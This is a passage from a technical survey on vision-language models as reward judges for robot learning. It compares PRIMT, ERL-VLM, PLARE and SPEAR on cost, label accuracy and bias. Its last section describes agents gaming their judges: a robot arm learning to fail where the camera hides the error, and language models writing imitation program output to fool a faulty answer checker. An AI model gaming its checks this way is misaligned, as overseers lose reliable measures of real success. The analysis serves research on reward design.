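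These edits are somewhat artificial. The language model changes a few steps and smooths the neighbouring ones but leaves the rest of the trajectory as it was, whereas a real hesitation might have changed everything that followed. The same kind of model both makes and checks the edits.

### What the extra queries cost

In the PRIMT experiments, the RL-VLM-F baseline received the same keyframes and prompt as PRIMT's VLM. PRIMT's final performance was 68% to 117% higher, depending on the benchmark, but its model fees were 39% to 47% higher and its training took 43% to 69% longer. On a harder task, in which two arms fit a peg into a hole, PRIMT's final success rate was 64%, compared with 33% for RL-VLM-F and 78% for a scripted teacher.

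Wang and colleagues also replaced GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini on two tasks, opening a door and inserting a peg. This cut the cost by 94% and performance by 16% to 26%, which they summarise as a 13-fold improvement in performance per dollar (roughly 0.8 of the performance for 0.06 of the cost). That ratio is misleading for someone who needs a working robot. PRIMT cost about $120 per task on average on Meta-World, so the smaller model would save roughly $113 but lose as much as a quarter of the performance. The smaller model makes more sense for early experiments or for a project with hundreds of tasks.

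### Asking for a rating

ERL-VLM, the rating method from Luu and colleagues, simplifies the VLM's judgment by showing it one segment at a time. Its largest gains over RL-VLM-F came in the ALFRED household, where the limit was 1,500 queries for 20 kitchen tasks, or 75 per task.

With so few queries, a rating can provide more information than a comparison. Seventy-five comparisons rank at most 75 pairs, and every abstention removes one. If the judge instead rates 75 segments, one per query, and calls 50 bad, 15 average and 10 good, each segment outranks every segment with a lower rating. That gives 10 × 15 + 10 × 50 + 15 × 50 = 1,400 ranked pairs.

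A wrong rating also produces many wrong comparisons. A failed attempt rated as good ranks above all the average segments and all the other failures, while a wrong comparison affects only one pair. Ratings also can't rank two segments in the same class, which is a serious limitation when nearly everything is bad. Ratings are therefore a good choice when queries are scarce and the judge is reasonably consistent, but the case for them is weaker when queries are plentiful. On Drawer Open, where both methods had 10,000 queries, comparisons (RL-VLM-F) did about as well as ratings (ERL-VLM), although ratings still did better on the soccer and sweeping tasks.

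The prompts in the ALFRED comparison also differed in more than whether they asked for ratings or preferences. ERL-VLM had Gemini rate every step in the segment, so one query about a 12-step clip returned 12 labels, while the competing prompt returned a single label for two whole clips. The rating prompt also told Gemini to give "average" to steps that seemed critical for reaching the goal, such as the target object coming into view. The comparison prompt contained no such advice. When an agent approached a mug but then turned away and picked up a bowl, Gemini rated its approach average and its later steps bad. Those ratings give the reward model far more information than a single preference for the other clip. A comparison prompt with similar hints and step-by-step answers might close much of the gap.

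### Learning from uneven and unreliable ratings

To learn from ratings, the reward model adds up its rewards over a segment and rescales the total to a number $\tilde R$ between 0 and 1 within the training batch. Boundaries $b_0 = 0, b_1, \dots, b_n = 1$ divide that range into $n$ rating classes. The predicted probability of class $i$ is then

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{-(\tilde R - b_i)(\tilde R - b_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-(\tilde R - b_j)(\tilde R - b_{j+1})}}$$

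If $\tilde R$ lies between $b_i$ and $b_{i+1}$, one bracket is positive and the other negative, so the exponent is positive and class $i$ gets the highest probability. With boundaries at 0, 0.6, 0.9 and 1, a segment with $\tilde R = 0.3$ gets probabilities of about 0.42 for bad, 0.32 for average and 0.25 for good.

The algorithm recalculates the class boundaries for each batch so that each class contains as many segments as the judge assigned to it. Every batch therefore needs examples of every rating, because a batch of only bad segments gives no information about where the other classes should begin.

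Luu and colleagues also chose a loss that limits the harm from wrong ratings. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the judge's rating. The usual cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, has a slope of size $1/p$, so ratings that the model considers unlikely have more influence. The slope is twice as steep at $p = 0.25$ as at $p = 0.5$. Their replacement, mean absolute error, equals $2(1-p)$ and has the same slope everywhere. Unlikely ratings therefore get no extra influence, which helps when many of them are wrong. The same change barely improved RL-VLM-F, and Luu and colleagues suspect that ambiguous comparisons hurt that method more than wrong labels do. They also tried label smoothing, which treats every label as slightly uncertain, but it didn't help.

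The best number of classes depended on the task. Two worked best for sweeping a puck into a hole, since the puck is either in or out, and three worked best for the drawer, which can be partly open. With two or four classes, Gemini sometimes gave low ratings to a drawer that was already open. Its ratings of the same segment could also vary between queries, even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to minimise randomness. Luu and colleagues recommend having the judge rate the same successful run several times before choosing the number of classes for a new task. This takes little effort and seems worth doing with any judge.

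They also tried the ratings on a real robot arm, using 50 recorded human-controlled demonstrations per task. On the drawer task, a policy trained on the rated recordings succeeded 60% of the time. The same training method with a reward only at the end of each demonstration reached 37%, and copying the demonstrations reached 23%. The robot experiment didn't include a policy trained on VLM comparisons.

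### Skipping the reward model

PLARE goes back to comparisons but has no reward model. It starts from a fixed set of recorded attempts, asks Gemini to compare pairs of segments from them, and trains the policy directly on the answers. The training method is contrastive preference learning. It takes the Bradley-Terry formula and replaces a segment's total reward with a score for how readily the policy would take the actions in that segment:

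$$S = \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{S_A}}{e^{S_A} + e^{\lambda S_B}}$$

Here $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy takes the recorded action, $\gamma$ gives later steps slightly less weight, and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are settings. If the judge prefers $A$, training makes the actions in $A$ more likely relative to those in $B$. With $\lambda$ at 1, the policy could lower the probability of the recorded actions equally in both segments without increasing the loss. A value below 1 penalises this, which keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the data.

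*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* tested PLARE on four Meta-World tasks, using recordings in which about half the attempts succeeded. Gemini made 10,000 comparisons. The table shows success rates in percent and how often Gemini's labels matched the benchmark's. Imitation means copying the recorded actions without labels. The last column shows contrastive preference learning with the benchmark's labels instead of Gemini's.

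| Task | Label accuracy | Imitation | RL-VLM-F | PLARE | Benchmark labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 70.0 | 61.5 | 67.4 | 84.9 | 87.0 |
| Sweep Into | 69.4 | 49.3 | 65.1 | 65.5 | 84.0 |
| Plate Slide | 80.7 | 39.1 | 49.0 | 58.7 | 57.0 |
| Door Open | 70.0 | 57.5 | 65.2 | 70.9 | 85.0 |

PLARE averaged 70.0%, compared with 61.7% for RL-VLM-F trained on the same labels. For each task, the PLARE figure uses the best setting of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it memorises fewer wrong labels. With one setting for all four tasks, PLARE would average 68.7%, so choosing the setting separately for each task accounts for little of the lead. RL-VLM-F may still have been at a disadvantage, because it was designed for agents that keep collecting new experience, and its reward model may have needed more tuning for fixed recordings.

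Leaving out pairs that Gemini labeled equal improved the average result on all four tasks, by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points. These pairs made up 3% of the labels for Drawer Open but 36% for Plate Slide, so on some tasks more than a third of the queries produced no useful label.

PLARE also trains faster. On Drawer Open it took 0.4 hours, compared with 1.3 for RL-VLM-F, and its networks were about a fifth of the size. But collecting the 10,000 comparisons from the VLM took around 10 hours for either method, so the time saved in training is small by comparison.

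The real-robot test covered two simple tasks, lifting a banana from a plate and opening a drawer. The researchers controlled the arm from a keyboard to record 100 attempts, and Gemini made 1,000 comparisons. PLARE had the highest success rate on both tasks, RL-VLM-F also learned them, and a CLIP-based reward failed completely. With only 10 trials per method, a modest difference between PLARE and RL-VLM-F could be due to chance.

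PLARE has no reward model to score new behaviour, so it learns only from the actions in its labelled recordings. If none of those recordings shows a good way to do the task, PLARE is unlikely to learn one from preferences among them.

### What each choice buys and costs

| Choice | What it buys | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Path drawn on the last image (VARP) | The route, in a single image | Camera calibration and recorded gripper positions |
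| Three evenly spaced frames (PLARE) | Some movement, using images alone | Brief events between frames disappear |
| Selected keyframes (PRIMT) | Pauses, sharp turns and changes of phase | More images, state data and thresholds for each benchmark |
| A second judge that reads coordinates (PRIMT) | Hesitation and direction that images miss | Object positions and extra queries |
| Repeated queries in shuffled order (PRIMT) | Protection against a judge that favours one position | Several times as many queries |
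| Ratings (ERL-VLM) | More information per query, with no abstentions | No ranking within a class, and a scale to choose for each task |
| No reward model (PLARE) | Faster training with fewer parts to tune | No way to score new behaviour |

None of the four papers tests sketches, keyframes and ratings against one another with the same judge, so the success rates don't show which is best, but the practical requirements are easier to compare. A real robot tracks its own gripper's position, so a path sketch needs little beyond a calibrated camera. Finding the coordinates of a cube or a door handle takes a separate vision system, which can make mistakes. PRIMT avoided this problem by training in simulation, where the simulator provides the coordinates, and then moving the finished policy to a real arm. The arm lifted a block in 7 of 10 trials and stacked one in 6 of 10, but PRIMT's judges had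 never assessed a real robot's behaviour.

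## How often are VLM labels right?

The accuracy of VLM labels depends mainly on how much the two segments differ. A VLM may almost never confuse an open drawer with a closed one, yet do little better than chance when comparing a drawer open by one centimetre with one open by two. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which pairs the VLM labelled.

### Similar pairs and different pairs

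In the RL-VLM-F experiment, Wang and colleagues compared the VLM's labels with those of a scripted teacher. They sorted the image pairs into ten bins by how much the two images differed in true task progress. On every task, correct labels generally became more common as the difference grew, while wrong labels and abstentions became rarer. The trend was clearest for CartPole, Open Drawer and Soccer. Correct labels outnumbered wrong ones on every task.

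*SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran a more controlled test on five open VLMs with 8 to 78 billion parameters. It took both images in each pair from a single recorded demonstration of a Meta-World task and varied the number of frames between them. The prompt told the VLM to answer conservatively.

| Frames between the images | Abstentions (%) | Accuracy when the VLM answered (%) | Tasks included |
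|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 75.9 | 61.5 | 4 |
| 6–10 | 70.5 | 84.9 | 4 |
| 11–20 | 67.4 | 97.1 | 4 |
| 21–30 | 48.3 | 99.2 | 3 |
| 31 or more | 28.3 | 99.7 | 2 |

Out of 100 queries about images one to five frames apart, the VLMs would answer about 24 and get about 9 of those wrong. At more than 30 frames apart, they would answer about 72, with less than one mistake on average. At 11 to 20 frames, the answers were nearly always right, but the VLMs still declined two queries in three. With a cautious prompt, then, moderately similar pairs mostly produce no label, and only very similar pairs produce many wrong labels.

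Abstentions fell partly because some tasks drop out of the table. Door closing, which had the most abstentions at every gap where it appeared, is missing from the last row. But the trend also holds for the two tasks that appear in all five rows, opening a drawer and pressing a button. Their average abstention rate fell from 69% to 28%, and their accuracy rose from 59% to 99.7%.

These figures are probably too optimistic for an agent in training. In a demonstration, the task moves steadily towards completion, so frames that are further apart look more different and also differ more in progress. An untrained agent may hover, knock the object over or undo its own progress, so two of its failures can look very different without either being closer to the goal. In PLARE, which used recordings in which about half the attempts succeeded, Gemini's labels matched the benchmark's labels only 69% to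 81% of the time.

Wu and colleagues also report an overall accuracy of 92.3% for the conservative prompt, while a simple average of the five rows is 88.5%. The higher figure may give more weight to easy pairs, which the VLMs answered more often. A different mix of gaps would change the average even if the VLMs stayed the same.

### Newer judges on robot video

Several groups have tested newer VLMs against people's judgements of robot videos. In *R2S-Eval*, Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) had three people compare 200 pairs of videos and took the majority choice. Eight open VLMs, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, then described each video and picked the better one in each pair, with no option to abstain. The VLMs agreed with the majority 82.9% of the time on LIBERO, a simulated manipulation benchmark. In a simulation built to match a real humanoid robot, the results for the individual models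 average 90.9% agreement, although the paper gives the average as 91.9%.

The higher agreement in the second simulation is probably due more to easier pairs than to better judges. Three of the six policies in that test succeeded in over half of their real-world trials, and the other three in fewer than 8%, so many pairs compared a fairly competent policy with one that almost always failed. With only 200 pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of four or five percentage points, so the test can't reliably rank the judges.

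A VLM that does well in one test can do badly in another. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested VLMs on pairs of robot videos that people had marked as a win, a loss or a tie for the first video. GPT-5-mini matched the human label 82.4% of the time, Qwen3-VL-4B 55.8% and Qwen3-VL-8B 52.8%. On LIBERO, the same two Qwen models had agreed with people on 80.5% and 83.5% of pairs. The tie option explains part of the gap, because a judge with three choices is less likely to be right by chance and must also decide whether a visible difference is large enough to matter. The videos and prompts also differed. Specialised training helps with such pairs. *Robometer* (2026) describes a judge trained on robot data whose accuracy on pairs of different quality was 27% better than that of RL-VLM-F's final-frame prompting.

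*TrustRoboReward* also provides some support for using comparisons rather than scores. For every model tested, pairwise verdicts matched human judgements more closely than scores did. GPT-5-mini's scores were inconsistent with its own pairwise verdicts on about a third of the pairs.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of VLM scores on a benchmark of 2,831 robot episodes. Each VLM watched a video and rated the final result from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion), and its rating was compared with a reference score that a person had checked. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69 points on average, GPT-5 by 0.81 and Gemini 3 Pro by 0.85. Errors of that size rarely change which of two attempts ranks higher when one deserves a 1 and the other a 5, but they can easily reverse the order when the attempts deserve a 3 and a 4.

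Errors also varied widely between robots and scenes, which the averages don't show. Gemini 3 Pro's average error was 0.40 on one set of recordings, the lowest of the 22 models, and 1.49 on another. Lee and colleagues had created many of the failures artificially, by cutting a successful video short or pairing it with a different instruction. On the 1,000 episodes from RoboArena, where the robots' failures and successes were real, the errors of the three proprietary models rose to 0.86, 1.03 and 1.23. Someone choosing a judge should therefore test it on videos from their own robot and camera, since a model that ranks well overall may do poorly on them.

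These errors affect training. In a separate simulation, Lee and colleagues trained agents with reward models of varying accuracy. A reward model's accuracy on held-out episodes correlated strongly (0.83) with the agent's eventual success.

Researchers have mostly tested the most recent frontier models on a simpler question, whether an attempt succeeded. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) gave four of these models the task instruction and four frames from each video. The first two columns show balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on successes and on failures), and the last shows ordinary accuracy.

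| Model | One type of robot arm, 268 attempts (%) | Eight other settings, 459 attempts (%) | Clear community videos, 135 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3 | 77.8 | 92.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8 | 79.1 | 92.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9 | 73.9 | 94.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.5 | 74.4 | 92.6 |

Chen calls the eight other settings "unseen" because RoboJev, the specialised judge he trained, had no examples from them. He did not train the four frontier models on any of the settings, so their lower scores on these eight suggest that the videos are harder to judge. Sending more frames might help, but probably not enough to close the gap. An open model got only slightly better at separating successes from failures in these settings when it received ten frames instead of four, and its prompt also changed.

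The frontier models also estimated each attempt's probability of success, and Chen used these estimates to calculate AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. It can be read as the accuracy of a comparison. For the four models it was 98% to 99% on the single type of arm and 86% to 87% in the other settings. Because every pair in this calculation contains one success and one failure, the result doesn't show how well the models would rank two failures, which a reward model must do early in training.

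The community videos look easy partly because Chen left out the unclear ones. In 65 of 200 clips, the person labelling them could not tell whether the robot had succeeded, often because of the camera's view. A judge that had to label every clip would be guessing on many of these.

Judges can also be too strict. *OSCAR* (2026), which simulates robot video with a neural network, tested GPT-5 on 100 real robot clips, using 32 frames from each. GPT-5 agreed with the human labels on 45 of the 50 failures but only 33 of the 50 successes. A judge that mistakes a success for a failure may find no difference between that attempt and a failed one, and so abstain on a pair that should have been easy to label.

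### When there is nothing to compare

Most of the robots in these videos were following a trained policy or a human operator. An agent that has just started learning moves at random, so in most of its pairs the judge has no reason to prefer either video. The reward model needs examples of progress to learn a useful reward, but the agent needs such a reward before it can produce those examples.

Wang and colleagues suggested that future versions of RL-VLM-F should choose pairs that are both easy for the VLM to label and informative for the reward model, instead of drawing pairs at random. SPEAR does this, and also gives the agent a temporary reward so that better pairs appear sooner.

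SPEAR finds easy pairs by training a small network to predict whether the VLM will answer or abstain. The network compares the two images using features from a VLM's vision encoder. It compares matching regions as well as whole images, because a slightly open gripper may barely change the whole-image features. Training the network requires no extra labeling, because every query already shows whether the VLM answered. Wu and colleagues keep updating the network as the agent trains and reaches new situations, where the VLM may behave differently.

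An easy pair is useless if the reward model already knows the answer. SPEAR therefore multiplies the predicted chance of an answer, $D$, by the expected information gain:

$$\text{score} = D \times \big(H[\text{average prediction}] - \text{average of } H[\text{each prediction}]\big)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a choice between two options, it is 1 bit when each has a probability of 0.5 and 0 when the outcome is certain. The predictions come from different plausible reward models. Suppose one model gives image $A$ a 90% chance of winning and another gives it 10%. The average prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each prediction alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The gain is 0.53 bits, because the label would show which model is wrong. If both models had predicted 50%, the gain would be 0.

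Suppose the VLM has only a 20% chance of answering that first query. The query's score is then 0.2 × 0.53 = 0.11. A second pair, on which the models predict 80% and 20%, has a smaller gain of 0.28 bits, but with a 70% chance of an answer it scores 0.19, so SPEAR would choose it. SPEAR also spreads each batch over dissimilar pairs to avoid 40 nearly identical queries.

The network predicts whether the VLM will answer, not whether it will be right. The two were correlated in the frame-gap test, but if a VLM is confidently wrong about some kind of image, SPEAR will treat those pairs as easy and may select more of them. Wu and colleagues found that RL-VLM-F's prompt led the VLM to favour images by position. They addressed this separately by having the VLM analyse each image on its own before comparing them.

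Before any preference learning, SPEAR asks a VLM to write a simple reward function as code, so that the agent produces better pairs. The code may use only quantities that a real robot could measure, such as the distance between the gripper and the handle. This reward is too crude to define success, but it brings the agent to the drawer. Once the agent stops improving for a set number of episodes, SPEAR switches to the reward model, which has meanwhile been learning from preferences. After the switch, the agent sometimes hands control to a random policy for part of an episode to keep its behaviour varied, and does so less often as training continues.

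### What better queries save

Wu and colleagues measured the effect of query selection on the drawer task, with the warm-up reward switched off. They counted the queries each method needed to reach a 30% success rate:

| Method | Queries | Abstentions (%) | Usable labels | Total time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-VLM-F | 1,640 | 55.5 | 729 | 13.6 |
| SPEAR | 960 | 29.6 | 676 | 9.1 |

RL-VLM-F got usable labels from 44.5% of its 1,640 queries (about 729 labels), and SPEAR got them from 70.4% of its 960 (about 676). SPEAR made 41% fewer queries but used only 7% fewer labels. So nearly all the reduction in queries came from avoiding abstentions, and each usable label was only slightly more useful than a label from a random pair.

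SPEAR's 960 VLM queries took 8.4 hours, or about 30 seconds each. Retraining its prediction network after every batch of 40 queries added only about 46 minutes in total. A large open VLM on a laboratory's own hardware can therefore be slower than Christiano's contractors, who took a few seconds per pair, although the VLM can run without breaks.

To see which part of the selection rule mattered, Wu and colleagues replaced the VLM with a program that abstained and made mistakes at rates based on the frame-gap test. On the drawer task, agents trained with random pairs succeeded 14.0% of the time. Choosing pairs only for information gain raised this to 21.0%, choosing them only for how likely they were to get an answer raised it to 69.7%, and combining the two criteria raised it to 80.7%. Avoiding abstentions clearly mattered most, but the further gain from combining the criteria is less certain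 because results varied widely between runs. The program's mistakes depended only on the difference in benchmark reward between the two segments, so the experiment can't show how well the method works when labels are systematically biased.

In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues compared SPEAR with RL-VLM-F on six Meta-World tasks, using the same VLM, InternVL3-78B, for both. SPEAR's final success rate averaged 88.9%, compared with 65.1% for RL-VLM-F. Most of the difference came from two tasks. SPEAR's success rate was 86.4% on opening a drawer, compared with 33.9% for RL-VLM-F, and 67.0% on pressing a button, compared with 17.9%. Both methods succeeded at least 95% of the time on closing a drawer and closing a door.

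Better labels explain only part of this lead, since SPEAR also had the warm-up reward and extra exploration. A reward written entirely as code, without preferences, averaged 63.4%, so the warm-up alone would not have been enough. RL-VLM-F also did unusually badly on the drawer here. Chen and colleagues had seen it reach 100% at its best checkpoint with Gemini-2.0-Flash as the judge. A stronger judge might leave SPEAR less room for improvement.

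Accurate labels don't guarantee a good agent either. PEBBLE, with a scripted teacher whose labels were correct by definition, averaged only 51.4% in the same experiment. It had no warm-up reward, and the scripted teacher's preferences came from a benchmark reward that may not exactly match the success criterion.

Wu and colleagues then trained a real robot arm from scratch, with Qwen3-VL-8B judging 20 comparisons after every ten attempts. The policy converged after 720 comparisons for opening a drawer, 660 for opening a window and 500 for pushing a ball. Wu and colleagues don't report success rates for these tasks or compare the results with another method, so the experiment shows that the whole process can run on a real robot but not how well it works.

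A person still had to put the drawer, window or ball back after every attempt, about 364 times for the drawer. The researchers also confined the arm to a safe area and added a small penalty for pushing against obstacles, after finding that free exploration could lead the arm to press too hard on a handle. At the contractors' pace, comparing 720 pairs by hand would have taken an hour or less, while the robot needed about five hours for its movements alone.

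## Which errors do lasting harm, and can the agent exploit them?

Two VLM judges that each mislabel 20% of pairs can produce very different agents. If the errors are random, a reward model can average them out, given enough labels. But if a judge consistently overrates some feature of the behaviour, the reward model learns to reward that feature and the agent learns to produce it.

### Random noise and systematic bias

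Suppose a labeller prefers segment $A$ to segment $B$ with probability $P$. Random label noise flips each label with probability $e$, whatever the segments contain. The final label favours $A$ if the labeller chose $A$ and no flip occurred, or if the labeller chose $B$ and a flip did occur:

$$P' = (1-e)P + e(1-P) = e + (1-2e)P$$

As long as $e$ is below 0.5, $P'$ is above 0.5 whenever $P$ is, so the better segment still wins most of the time.

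With $e = 0.2$, a preference of 0.80 becomes 0.68. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, so the inferred gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but the reward model still ranks the two options correctly.

Noise does make labels less informative. In this example, it reduces $A$'s lead over an even split from 0.30 to 0.18, a factor of 0.6. The number of labels needed to distinguish a lead from chance grows with the inverse square of the lead, so it rises by a factor of 1/0.6², or about 2.8. For the majority to be two standard errors above an even split, we need about 31 noisy labels instead of 11 clean ones. At $e = 0.4$, the number of labels needed rises by a factor of 25, and at $e = 0.5$ the labels contain no information.

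Someone who knows the flip rate can build it into the formula and recover the original gap. Christiano and his co-authors allowed for random answers in this way, with $e = 0.05$.

Collecting more labels doesn't correct a systematic bias, and it makes the reward model more likely to learn the wrong ranking. Suppose segment $A$ is better than segment $B$ by 1.0, so that an unbiased judge would prefer it 73% of the time. If the actual judge overrates something in $B$ by 1.5, it chooses as if $B$ were better by 0.5 and prefers $B$ 62% of the time. The majority then favours $B$ about 80% of the time with 11 labels, and more than 99% of the time with 101. A better loss function can't correct the bias either, because the labels look exactly like those an unbiased judge would give if $B$ really were better by 0.5.

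If both segments have the overrated feature, the bias cancels out, so testing the judge on such pairs would not reveal it. But once the reward model has learned the bias, an agent that acquires the feature gains 1.5 in reward, which more than offsets losing 1.0 of real progress.

### When the same number of errors has different effects

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, tested the difference on a simulated robot arm that stacks a cube on another cube or puts it in a tray. In each round the arm made 100 attempts. A VLM judged whether each one had succeeded, rather than comparing attempts with each other, and the algorithm refitted the arm's controller to the attempts judged successful. In a control condition, the researchers shuffled the VLM's verdicts among the true successes and, separately, among the true failures. This kept the number of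 errors in each round the same but removed the link between the errors and what the attempts looked like.

The largest effect came with Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge. When it viewed the scene from a low camera in front of the tray, it tended to accept cubes lying on the table behind the tray. After training on data selected by its real verdicts, the arm left the cube there in 15.4% of attempts and succeeded in 75.8%. With shuffled verdicts, it left the cube there in 1.2% and succeeded in 92.8%. Real verdicts led to clearly more of the failures under study than shuffled ones in four of the eight combinations of judge, task and camera. In the other four, the difference was small or uncertain. Each combination had only five runs.

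Work on language models supports this. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models to do arithmetic and deliberately added errors to the program that checked their answers. Moderate random errors slowed learning but barely changed the final result. So did rejecting correct answers that used a certain format, because the models learned to avoid the format. Accepting wrong answers that contained a particular word did more damage. When the word was "Certainly", performance levelled off below normal. When it was "python", performance fell to nearly zero because the models learned to write imitation program output containing an arbitrary number. The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes, because a model can learn to trigger an error that was rare at first.

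An error is most dangerous when the agent can trigger it and gains by doing so. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty answer checkers, makes the same distinction. In the studies it covers, systematic errors that the trained model cannot trigger reduce accuracy gradually or have a limited effect. Random errors can also lower the final result when the training budget is fixed, according to the review. This matters for VLM judges because their users usually don't have the budget for 2.8 times as many queries.

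Errors that depend on what the images show can do less harm than random ones. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used Qwen2.5-VL-7B to compare images from CartPole, the pole-balancing task. Judged against a scripted teacher's labels, 45.8% of the model's labels were wrong. The agent still achieved a return of −201, while an agent trained with the same share of random errors achieved −2,237 (higher is better). Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of similar images, where choosing the wrong one makes little difference to the reward. But none of the agents solved Meta-World's soccer task, where 30% to 46% of the labels from three sizes of the model were wrong.

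Li and colleagues also deliberately placed errors in a scripted teacher's labels. On a simulated running task with 40% wrong labels, an agent's return was 309 when the errors were random and 270 when they fell mainly on similar segments, a small difference given how much the runs varied. When the errors fell on the pairs the reward model was least certain about, the return was 2. All these agents used an algorithm that tries to filter out wrong labels, but it evidently could not cope with errors on those pairs. Many methods choose these uncertain pairs for labelling, so they will collect the most damaging errors if the judge is also unreliable on them.

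### Order bias and mixed-up images

Wu and colleagues report that the VLM they used in SPEAR tended to favour the second candidate when given RL-VLM-F's original prompt, but they don't say how often. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) measured order bias in a different task, choosing the best image for a written prompt from a small set. A Qwen model picked the first image in 44.8% of calls, compared with 27.8% expected from an unbiased judge. On 54% of prompts, its choice changed when the images appeared in a different order. Replacing the letters A to D with arbitrary codes made the bias stronger, so the letters were not the cause. In *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models* (2025), reordering the images made about 25% of GPT-4o's predictions inconsistent.

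One of these judges favoured the first image and another the last, so no fixed correction would work for both, but randomising the order does. Suppose again that $A$ is better by 1.0, and that the judge adds 1.5 to whichever segment comes second. It prefers $A$ 92% of the time when $A$ comes second and 38% when $A$ comes first. If the order is random, with equal chances, it prefers $A$ 65% of the time on average. An unbiased judge would prefer $A$ 73% of the time, so for this pair the order bias has the same effect as flipping 17% of the labels at random. However large the bias, it helps $A$ in one order exactly as much as it hurts $A$ in the other, so the better segment always keeps a majority.

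RL-VLM-F draws both images at random, so the order bias in its labels should already act mostly as noise. If a program always put the newer image second, the bias would become systematic, and a judge that favoured the second image would report progress whatever the agent had done.

Randomising the order still wastes labels. Asking about the same images in several orders and keeping only consistent answers gives cleaner labels but takes more queries. In *When the Judge Acts*, the Qwen model gave the same answer in every order on 46% of prompts. On these, its advantage over a random choice was 0.123, compared with 0.047 on all prompts. Training the judge also helps, but only partly. When *VisionQ* (2026), a benchmark for comparing the outputs of computer vision methods, shifted every output by one position, a specially trained judge's answer followed the output on 58% of questions, up from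 37% before training. Training made the judge's answers depend more on the images, but not more on the criterion for comparing them. Changing the criterion in the question altered fewer of the trained judge's answers than of the original model's.

The other problem in SPEAR was that the VLM sometimes attributed features of one image to the other. If the drawer is open only in image $A$ but the judge describes it as open in both, the pair looks like a tie and yields no label. If the judge swaps the two drawers, the label is wrong. Shuffling can't prevent such errors, because both images are still in the same query. Wu and colleagues report that their prompt, which separates the analyses of the two images, greatly reduced both problems and let the agent learn tasks on which the original prompt had failed. They don't give separate results for each problem.

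### What the camera hides

Changing the order of the segments does not remove a bias that comes from the camera angle. A gripper that hides the gap beneath a cube hides it whether the image comes first or second.

Guan and colleagues showed how narrow such a blind spot can be. In their tray task, an attempt fails if the gripper is still holding the cube above the tray floor. They staged 160 such failures with the bottom of the cube above the tray's rim and 160 with it below, all viewed from the same low front camera. The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted 148 of the failures below the rim as successes and none of those above it. When the cube is below the rim, the tray wall can hide the gap under it.

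An earlier test of the same judge had missed this. The test included grasped cubes, but all of them were above the rim, and the judge rejected every failure shown from that camera. When the judge later selected training data for the arm, cubes still in the gripper made up 81% of the failures it accepted. Reporting accuracy separately for each type of failure would not have helped, because the problem lay within one type, grasped cubes.

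The arm's failures can move into the judge's blind spot even when the arm doesn't learn from the judge. In another experiment, training relied on the simulator, not the judge, to decide which attempts had succeeded. The trained arm succeeded in 97.0% of attempts, compared with 66.8% for a controller that never learned. Grasped cubes that the judge wrongly accepted fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of all attempts. But the judge accepted 50.0% of the remaining grasped cubes, compared with 31.1% for the untrained controller, because more of them were below the rim. The controller used the same height setting whether or not it released the cube, so learning to place cubes lower had probably also lowered the ones it failed to release. This explanation may not apply to neural network policies, which need not share settings in this way. About half of the increase in the judge's acceptance rate for grasped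 cubes also appeared when the algorithm refitted the controller to every attempt, successful or not.

A higher success rate makes monitoring less of a problem in absolute terms, but a judge that misses half of the remaining failures is a poor source of labels for removing them. During training, the judge's accuracy therefore needs checking on new examples of the agent's current failures.

Changing the camera at random dilutes viewpoint bias but doesn't cancel it the way shuffling cancels order bias, because an accurate camera has no opposite error to offset a misleading one's. Suppose segment $A$ is better than segment $B$ by 1.0, but one of two cameras raises $B$'s apparent quality by 1.5. The judge prefers $A$ 38% of the time with that camera and 73% with the other, so $A$ wins narrowly, with an average of 55%. If the misleading camera adds 2.5 instead, $A$'s average falls to 46% and $B$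 wins despite being worse.

A stronger remedy, used by Guan and colleagues, is to show the judge a second view of every attempt it accepted from the first, and to count the attempt as a success only if the judge accepts both. In the setting where the arm had learned to leave cubes behind the tray, this raised the success rate in this series of runs from 75.6% to 94.0%. Across all eight settings, the final rate was between 93.8% and 97.4%, close to the 97.0% from training on true outcomes. Requiring higher confidence from the judge was less reliable. It helped in several settings, but in one it discarded so many real successes that the success rate fell from 91.4% to 72.8%.

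### Early success and invented events

Some errors are about timing. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a VLM judged at each moment whether a robot had finished assembling a nut. It often marked the task complete too early. During training, the VLM's reward kept rising, but the agent never completed the task. An agent that receives the full reward just short of the goal gains no more by reaching it.

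The reward curve in this experiment looked like successful learning, and only the environment's record of task completion showed the failure. Training therefore needs a measure of success that doesn't come from the judge. In simulation, this can be a program that reads the positions of the objects. On a real robot, it may have to be a person or a sensor.

A judge can also report events that never happened, as PRIMT's text-only judge did when it credited both attempts with opening a door. Random errors of this kind add noise, but if a visible cue triggers them, such as a gripper resting on a handle, the agent can learn to produce that cue.

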